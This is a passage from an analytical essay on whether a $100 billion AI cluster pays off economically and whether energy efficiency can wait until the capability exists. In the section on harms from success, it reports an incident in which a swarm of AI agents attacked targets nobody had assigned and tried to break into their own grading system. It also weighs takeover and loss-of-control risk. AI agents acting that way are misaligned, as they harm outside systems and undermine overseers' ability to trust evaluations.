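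The cost to society can also exceed the $100 billion. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres had fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The AI boom probably caused part of that fall by pushing up interest rates. The power plants also add emissions. In Furman's simulation, if the whole boom ended and the stock market lost its AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, a real loss but well short of a recession.

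### Growth models that favour far more spending

Some economists have tried to calculate how much the world should spend on AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI development and the world economy affect each other. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people now do and run more "digital workers" on each task. The extra output then pays for further investment. The model searches for the spending path that maximizes the value of a typical household's lifetime consumption.

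With the model's default settings, about a fifth of world output goes to AI immediately. Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 60 times what the five biggest hyperscalers invested that year. If this estimate were even roughly right, a $100 billion cluster would be far too small.

Such large investment makes sense in the model because growth speeds up long before AI can do everything. Economists had expected the remaining human tasks to hold output back, as when a factory speeds up every machine but one (the "Baumol effect"). GATE includes this bottleneck through a parameter ρ, with a default of −0.65, which makes tasks complements with an elasticity of about 0.6. A simplified version of the formula, without capital, shows how tight the bottleneck is. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a share *f* of tasks and people move to the rest, output can rise by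 at most a factor of

*(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)*

Automating 30% of tasks allows output to rise at most 2.5-fold, and automating half allows at most a 5.8-fold rise. Over five years, a 2.5-fold rise is growth of 20% a year, close to what Potlogea and Ho report for 30% automation in the full model. If the displaced workers find no new tasks, the exponent is only 1/ρ and the limits fall to 1.7-fold and 2.9-fold.

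Several of the model's assumptions push the investment up. It assumes that enough effective compute can automate any task, that software can replace people in physical work without the cost of robots, and that data never run short. In the basic version, investors also know in advance how much computation each task requires, so they don't risk building too much. The model's technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that a single benevolent planner makes all the decisions, which leaves out competition between companies and the question of who collects the profits.

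Optional settings relax some of these assumptions. One, which assumes that developers capture only part of the value of their research, barely changes investment in 2025 by itself. Another makes investors uncertain, with a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. They can find out whether this limit exists only by training larger models and testing them. With both settings on, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. Even with an added rule that displaced workers never find new tasks, growth is still 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks.

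Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's literal forecasts. They consider its prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and that prediction astonished the economists who reviewed the model on the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They list possible reasons why investors spend so much less than the amount the model implies they should, such as the cost of robots and fear of future regulation or taxes, but say they can't identify the main one. They still conclude that the world is probably investing too little, although they would weigh this against the harm AI might do.

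A 60-fold gap between the model and actual investors could mean that the investors are too cautious, but errors in the model are at least as likely an explanation. The model also leaves out effects that would raise growth, notably faster progress in technologies other than AI. It therefore supports only the conclusion that $100 billion is a small price if AI can automate a large share of all work. The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do this, so it provides no evidence for it.

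### Why the gains may be small or slow

Acemoglu's much lower estimate comes from a simple rule, a version of Hulten's theorem:

*productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks*

If AI affects 5% of the economy by value and cuts costs there by 13%, productivity rises 0.65%. If it affects 20% and cuts costs there by 30%, productivity rises 6%. The rule works well for modest changes to existing tasks, but it does not cover a large new supply of artificial workers, which produces most of the growth in GATE. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI will be able to do. Acemoglu used estimates from 2024 or earlier, before agents could complete 41% of a set of paid freelance projects, so his share of affected tasks now looks too low.

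If he were right, a $100 billion project would be a poor investment for society. The $1.9 trillion in the table is the total value of AI's contribution to US productivity over a decade. A $100 billion project is about 1% of the $10.3 trillion build-out that Van Nieuwerburgh projects, so its proportional share of that value would be about $18 billion. The comparison is rough because developers also sell abroad, and because a productivity gain is already net of part of the cost of the machines.

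The gains visible so far are small. According to Furman, the data-centre boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about one percentage point of it. His simulation covers only the effects of the spending, not any gain in productivity, so it doesn't test whether the investment will pay off. He sees signs of productivity gains that are "debatable and not large".

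In July he told 冯 that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019. Half a percent of US GDP is about $160 billion a year. His guess is three-quarters of Acemoglu's ceiling for a whole decade. However, the guess is for output per hour, which also rises when workers have more equipment.

By contrast, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effects on overall productivity are still small and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has older causes. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, labour productivity grew about 2.5% in the year to March 2026, but total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their staff and machines,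 grew only 0.07%.

Weak early results are normal for a technology with many uses. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual order, in which the technology gets better and cheaper, firms invest in it and adopt it, and gains appear in national statistics only later. Productivity may even fall at first, while employees spend time learning and reorganising, and then rise, a pattern economists call a J-curve. A Stanford economist quoted in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) believes the rise began in 2025. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well and already gain a lot from it. He is fairly optimistic because the rest could follow even if the models stopped improving.

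How long the others take matters a great deal because the chips last only four or five years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the models improve. In medicine, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find faster ways to test them. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by AI agents.

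If slow adoption delayed the gains in the middle row of the table by ten years, their present value would drop from $29 trillion to $13 trillion. Society would then break even at a chance of only 0.76%. The developer would fare worse, because its chips would be obsolete before most customers arrived. It would do better to wait, because if price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, the computing power of today's $100 billion cluster would cost about $14 billion in five years.

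Judging by revenue, adoption seems to be faster than this, at least in software. According to a calculation by You and Bye, the leading developers' revenue would equal the present world economy in about six years if it kept tripling every year. They don't expect that to happen, but each additional year of tripling would make slow adoption harder to believe.

### The argument that a rival will spend the money anyway

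Waiting for cheaper chips is a poor plan if a competitor takes the market in the meantime. Developers can therefore have good reason to spend $100 billion even when they expect to lose money on it.

Suppose that *n* developers with equal chances each spend $100 billion to compete for a market worth $300 billion to the winner. Each can expect

*profit = $300 billion ÷ n − $100 billion*

If developers each spend $100 billion competing for a prize worth $300 billion, two can each expect to make $50 billion. With three they break even, and with four each loses $25 billion on average. A company that would lose an existing business worth $50 billion by staying out is still better off spending, so all four may go ahead and spend a total of $400 billion, more than the prize is worth.

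Rivals weaken the social case for one more project. If each project has an independent 10% chance of success, four of them give a 34% chance that at least one succeeds, and a fifth raises it to 41%. The fifth adds less than seven percentage points, compared with ten if it were the only project. In practice the fifth would add even less, since the projects use similar methods and would probably fail for the same reasons.

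Governments can make a similar argument in which the return is power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argues that a careful company in the lead can start a "race to the top". For example, he says that when job candidates choose Anthropic for its safety practices, other companies start to copy those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

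Critics reply that spending to stay ahead of rivals also helps create them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it too. Since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the lead is worth encouraging others in this way. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as controls on chip exports, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

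The argument is therefore stronger for a single company than for a government. A company cannot control its competitors' budgets, and competition law may forbid it from agreeing with them to spend less. A government can set rules for all the companies in its country and negotiate with other governments.

### When success itself does harm

The break-even figures for society assume that success is good. Developers could also lose control of a capable system, criminals could misuse it, or its owners could gain too much power. If *q* is the chance that success ends in harm worth *H*, the formula becomes

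*expected gain = Δp × [(1 − q) × V − q × H] − C*

The part in square brackets is negative when *q* is larger than *V* ÷ (*V* + *H*). Above that point, a higher chance of success makes the project worse, even if the computing is free.

The clearest warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

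If success were worth $29 trillion, damage of that size would hardly change the calculation, but a disaster that ended civilisation would. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and a US productivity gain of 10% is worth about $3 trillion a year. For that gain, the break-even value of *q* is 3 ÷ 103, or about 3%. If general AI added $50 trillion a year, the break-even value would be 50 ÷ 150, or about 33%. Both figures are too high because they include only lost output, not the value of the lives lost. Risk therefore still matters even with the largest estimates of the benefit, particularly since a system powerful enough to produce such benefits would probably also be more dangerous.

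Amodei objects to treating *q* as a fixed chance. He thinks it depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Nobody has a reliable way to measure *q*, so a developer can't show that it is below either threshold.

In November Amodei proposed that US law require risk assessments, outside testing and audits of frontier models, and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. He also proposed limiting how fast AI can build its own successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Under his proposals, the government would also have powers to control the pace of development.

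A 90-day wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger even slightly. At 8% interest, it lowers the value of success by about 1.9%. If success is worth $3 trillion a year, the wait is justified when it cuts the chance of losing everything by 0.06 of a percentage point. If success is worth $50 trillion a year, the cut has to be about 0.6 of a point. The developer's own cost is also small. If a $100 billion cluster earned nothing for 90 days, its owner would lose $6 billion to $7 billion, and in practice the cluster could keep serving customers. The larger risk for the developer is that a competitor doesn't wait, which is why Amodei wants the rules to apply to every frontier developer.

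Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. That gives Amodei a motive to favour rules that preserve Anthropic's lead, though it does not show that the rules are wrong.

Concentrated power can do harm even if the technology works as its owners intend. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) doubts whether existing political and social systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. A calculation that only adds up dollars treats $29 trillion for one company's shareholders as equal to the same sum spread over the whole population. Taxes, competition and open models could spread the gains more widely, but a developer with general AI might be able to resist taxes and outspend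 both its competitors and the developers of open models.

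## Whether energy efficiency can wait until the capability exists

A developer that wants general AI could first build it with any method that works, then make it efficient.

1. Electricity is a small part of what a large model costs, so saving it early saves little money.
2. A working system shows engineers which calculations matter and which they can cut. Before it exists, they may spend years optimising a design that never works.
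3. A successful model uses most of its energy after release, so savings matter most once many people use it.
4. A developer should therefore not delay its first capable system to save energy.

The figures support the claim about cost, and the history of language models mostly supports the claim about optimisation. But even cheap electricity can be hard to get, and a developer with more chips than it can power gains far more from an efficient design than it saves on its electricity bill.

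### The electricity bill

A $100 billion cluster built in New Carlisle's proportions draws about 3 gigawatts with cooling. At full power, a 100-day run uses

*3 gigawatts × 2,400 hours = 7,200 gigawatt-hours = 7.2 terawatt-hours*

An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so the run would use as much electricity as 680,000 households use in a year. At $70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $0.5 billion, or 0.5% of the cluster's price. Running the cluster continuously for four years would use about $7 billion of electricity.

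It is fairer to compare the cost of electricity with the run's amortised cost of about $7 billion, since the run uses up only part of the hardware's life. Electricity adds about 7% to that amount. Epoch AI's cost model for a typical one-gigawatt site gives a similar share. It assumes that the computing equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, cooling and electrical losses add 14%, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity then costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the site's total yearly cost of $8.5 billion.

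Electricity's share was larger for GPT-3. Cottier put it at about a fifth of the hardware cost, partly because he assumed a price of 13 cents. The share may slowly rise again, because AI hardware's energy efficiency is improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, slightly less than the 49% improvement in price-performance. If both trends continue and power prices stay the same, electricity will still make up only about 9% of the total in five years.

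Halving the cluster's electricity use would save about $0.9 billion a year. The owner has to recover about $30 billion a year on hardware that lasts four years, whether or not the chips are running. If the efficiency work left the chips idle for more than about six weeks, the delay would cost more than the work would save over four years.

### How models became cheaper after they worked

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the output of a large one. DistilBERT, a 2019 example, was 40% smaller than the language model it imitated and kept 97% of its score on a set of language tests. The large model must be built before anyone can distil it, so this technique supports the argument that efficiency can wait until the capability exists.

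A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, which cuts the arithmetic by about 94% compared with a model of the same size that uses them all. The chips still have to hold every parameter in memory. Developers can also store a finished model's parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, so that the chips move less data. They can then compare the compressed model's answers with the original's.

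Some work on efficiency came before the capability and helped to create it, which complicates the argument for waiting. Researchers published modern versions of distillation in 2015 and of sparse language models in 2017, years before large language models were useful. The transformer spread partly because it trained efficiently on parallel chips.

After AI models first reached a given level of capability, the price of that capability fell quickly. OpenAI's o3, an early-2025 model, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Across five benchmarks, Roodman and Bye found that the lowest price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI had earlier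 reported falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

Studies of the whole market find much slower price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a given capability changed each month. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar method but gives more weight to the models that customers use most.

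| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 9-fold to 900-fold | Cheapest model that reaches a given score |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | Cheapest model that reaches a given score |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold | Models in use, weighted by use |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) | All listed models |

A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets roughly the 13-fold fall in price, at least on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Customers who stay with one model save little, because both market studies found that a model's own price hardly changes after release. Zhu found no further fall between January and July 2026, and the available data did not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task.

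Prices are also only a rough guide to energy use. Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall would come from shrinking profit margins. A reader, Nils Lehr, added that investors cover the losses of some AI companies, which can keep prices below cost.

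Direct evidence on energy still points to large savings. The International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. Google measured this on its own machines and left out the energy used for training. Ostrovsky gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

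Newer hardware adds to these savings. Worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of raw computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 systems, though this figure is a best case for one AI model.

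The buildings offer less room for improvement. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* attributes the largest past saving to moving work from inefficient company data centres to modern cloud sites, which AI developers already use. Cooling and losses add 14% to the equipment's power use, so eliminating them would save only 12% of the total.

### Training once and answering many times

A model's energy use over its life is

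*total energy = training energy + number of requests × energy per request*

The 7.2 terawatt-hour training run uses as much energy as 12 trillion chatbot messages at 0.6 watt-hours each. A billion people sending ten messages a day would take more than three years to send that many, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Training a model used only for simple chat could therefore take more energy than answering all its messages.

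The IEA estimates, however, that reasoning, agent and video tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text request. At a thousand times the energy of a text request, a task uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours, and 12 billion tasks would use as much energy as the training run. A billion people giving an agent one such task a day would use that much in twelve days. If general AI means agents that do office work all day, the claim that energy savings matter most after release is right.

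But developers also do a great deal of inference before release, to train models with reinforcement learning and to run their research agents. More efficient inference therefore saves energy during development and lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

### What the brain's 20 watts shows

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the cluster's 3 gigawatts would power 150 million brains. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years of learning, and the training run would use as much energy as two million brains do in that time.

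This proves that general intelligence doesn't require gigawatts, and that large savings are physically possible. It doesn't show how to achieve them or how long that would take. The comparison also favors the brain, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the 3.5 megawatt-hours don't include the energy evolution used. And a developer can train a model once and run many copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

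We also can't tell from the brain's power use how inefficient today's chips are, because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second a reasonable range for the computation needed to match the brain's abilities. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 1.4 kilowatts with cooling. If matching the brain also takes 10¹⁵, the brain is 70 times as efficient as the H100. At 10¹⁷ the brain is 7,000 times as efficient, and at 10¹³ the H100 is slightly more efficient.

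AI may already be as energy-efficient as the human brain for a single answer. A chatbot's reply uses about 0.6 watt-hours, which would power a brain for just under two minutes, and most people need longer than that to write a good answer. An agent task that uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours takes as much energy as a brain uses in 30 hours. That is inefficient if a person could do the task in an hour, but efficient if it would take them a month.

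### When power runs out before money

In the capability-first argument, electricity is worth only its price. That is reasonable if a developer can buy as much as it wants. But if chips stand idle because the site has no more power, each megawatt-hour saved elsewhere at the site lets some of them run. The owner of the $100 billion cluster has to recover $25 billion to $30 billion in hardware costs a year, and the cluster uses about 26 terawatt-hours a year. The hardware therefore costs about $1,000 per megawatt-hour, roughly 15 times the $70 price of the electricity.

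With a fixed supply of power, the size of a run depends directly on efficiency:

*training FLOP = power in watts × seconds × FLOP per joule*

When power is limited, doubling the FLOP per joule doubles the compute available for a training run. At New Carlisle, a gigawatt of computing equipment supports about 790,000 H100-equivalents. Based on the Foxconn chairman's figures for Nvidia's Rubin racks, a one-gigawatt site supports about 2.3 million, so a developer limited to one gigawatt could train a model almost three times as large with the newer chips.

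Developers rarely have to choose between capability and efficiency when they buy chips, because newer ones usually offer more speed per dollar and per watt. They still have to choose how fast to run the chips, because a chip generally uses less energy per operation at a lower speed. A developer short of chips should run them fast and accept the extra energy use, while one short of power should run more of them slowly.

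Ostrovsky thinks that operators willing to pay for chips will probably manage to pay for power too. That may be true over several years, but waiting for power plants and grid connections is expensive once the chips have arrived.

### The Green AI proposal

The best-known call to put efficiency first came before the present boom. In *Green AI* (2019), Roy Schwartz and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI objected to what they called "Red AI", meaning research that buys better results with ever more computation. They described the cost of a result as

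*cost ∝ E × D × H*

"Green AI" estimates that the computation behind an AI result is proportional to *E* × *D* × *H*, where *E* is the computation needed to process one example, *D* is the amount of training data, and *H* is the number of experiments needed to choose the settings. In a sample of papers from leading conferences, it found that most aimed only at accuracy. It proposes that researchers publish the FLOP behind each result and that reviewers treat efficiency as an achievement alongside accuracy. It also raises the concern that students and small universities can no longer take part in the research.

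The field did the opposite. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and the largest developers have since stopped publishing how much computation they use. If the whole field had limited itself to small budgets in 2019, researchers might have learned much later what large models can do. However, Schwartz and colleagues asked for measurement, not a limit. Scaling laws provide much of that measurement, and developers adopted them because they help in building larger models.

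### Why savings may not reduce total use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power made engines worth using in more places. Suppose that the energy and the price of an AI task both fall by a factor *k*. If a 1% lower price raises use by ε%, then

*new total energy ÷ old total energy = k^(ε − 1)*

Total energy falls when ε is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. The IEA estimates that energy per task fell about tenfold a year, while electricity use by AI data centres rose 50% in 2025. If both figures described the same work, the number of tasks grew 15-fold and ε was about 1.2. This is only an illustration, because people also used AI more as the models improved, and many of the new tasks needed more energy than the old ones.

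CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post, likewise predicts that cheaper models will raise total spending. So far growth has exceeded the efficiency savings, since the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year despite better chips.

The effect on total energy use depends on the type of saving. Electricity is about 7% of the cost, so halving only the electricity lowers the cost of a task by 3.5%. Even with ε at 1.2, use would rise by about 4% and total energy would still fall by almost half. A method that halves the chip time for each task also halves the hardware cost, which makes many new uses affordable. Where power is the limit, a developer will use almost any saving to run more chips.

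Making models efficient, whether now or later, therefore does not guarantee that AI will use less energy. Limiting total energy use or emissions requires a cap or a price on them.

### Emissions and local costs

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand, and expects consumption by AI-focused sites to triple over the same period. A $100 billion cluster running all year would add 26 terawatt-hours, over 5% of the 2025 total. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and 5% of the United States', according to Our World in Data, and AI sites probably account for about 2% of the American total.

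A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas supplied all the power, the 100-day run would emit about 3 million tonnes and four years of operation about 42 million. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from each tonne at $190. On that estimate, the run would do about $0.55 billion of damage, slightly more than the cost of its electricity, and four years of operation would do about $8 billion.

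Adding that to the bill would not make the cluster unaffordable, but the developer does not normally pay it. The emissions are also certain and come before any benefits, which may never arrive. The IEA projects that data-centre emissions worldwide will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, still only about 2% of emissions from electricity.

Such averages mean little to people who live near a site. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines for its first Colossus site, reportedly without pollution controls. Pollution controls would have cut the turbines' emissions directly, but more efficient chips would hardly have helped if xAI had run more of them on the same turbines.

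The effect on electricity prices is harder to judge. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less in states with many data centres than the national average. More customers can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs of power lines, as long as the system has spare capacity. But in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale prices were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres. Ostrovsky notes that some analysts instead blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts, since prices rose much less in Texas, where data centres are also growing fast.

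Flexible operation might relieve the grid more cheaply than better chips. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could serve another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. Losing 0.25% of its running time would cost the $100 billion cluster about $75 million a year. Stopping and restarting a large training run is technically difficult, which may be why few sites operate flexibly.

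### Betting on AI to solve the energy problem

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a strong version of the capability-first argument in October 2024. He was speaking at an energy summit held by a think tank he funds, as the critical newsletter Disconnect pointed out. Schmidt expected AI's energy needs to exceed any savings from efficiency, according to TechSpot. ITPro reported him as saying the world would miss its climate goals anyway and adding, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

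The bet has some support. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times the electricity data centres are expected to use in 2030, although much of the saving would be in fuels rather than electricity.

But most of these savings don't depend on general AI. Many would come from older, much smaller systems that control heating, factories or power grids. Energy companies told the agency that their main obstacle was a lack of digital skills. The faster economic growth that AI might bring could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, enough to cancel the savings. The IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to matter far more than either effect. A very capable system might invent better batteries or reactors, but people would still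 have to build them.

Schmidt also thought that companies would become more efficient to avoid large power bills. The bill is only 7% of the cost, so it is a weak incentive. Developers have a much stronger incentive in the scarcity of power and chips.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

Chips are the easiest part to correct later. If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, the chips that replace those in a four-year-old cluster will use about a quarter of the energy for the same arithmetic.

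Power plants last much longer than the clusters they supply. The IEA found that a site relying on its own gas plant has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs, to cope with breakdowns and swings in demand. For a 3-gigawatt cluster, that means 3.9 to 5.1 gigawatts of gas turbines, which the owner will want to use for decades even if the next cluster needs less power.

Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips, whatever their other merits. Today's AI chips are built for multiplying large matrices. A design closer to the brain, in which most parts stay inactive until a signal arrives, might use far less energy but would run badly on these chips. A developer that has spent $100 billion on them has little reason to try such a design. Waiting until general AI exists could therefore make the largest energy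 savings harder to achieve, though nobody has yet shown that brain-like designs can match large language models.

### Which order is better

Building the capability first makes sense when power is available at close to its normal price, few people use the system yet, and the developer will replace the hardware within a few years. Under these conditions, even a short delay to improve efficiency costs more than the electricity it saves. Distillation and the compression of finished models can also wait, since both need a working model to start from.

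Efficiency should come before capability when power limits the size of the run, when the same improvement also saves chip time, or when the decision will last for decades. A developer should therefore choose chips by work per watt if its site is short of power, and should settle the cooling and the source of electricity before it builds. If neighbours would bear the pollution or higher prices, the developer's own accounts are a poor guide to whether efficiency can wait, so regulators have to make it pay those costs from the start.
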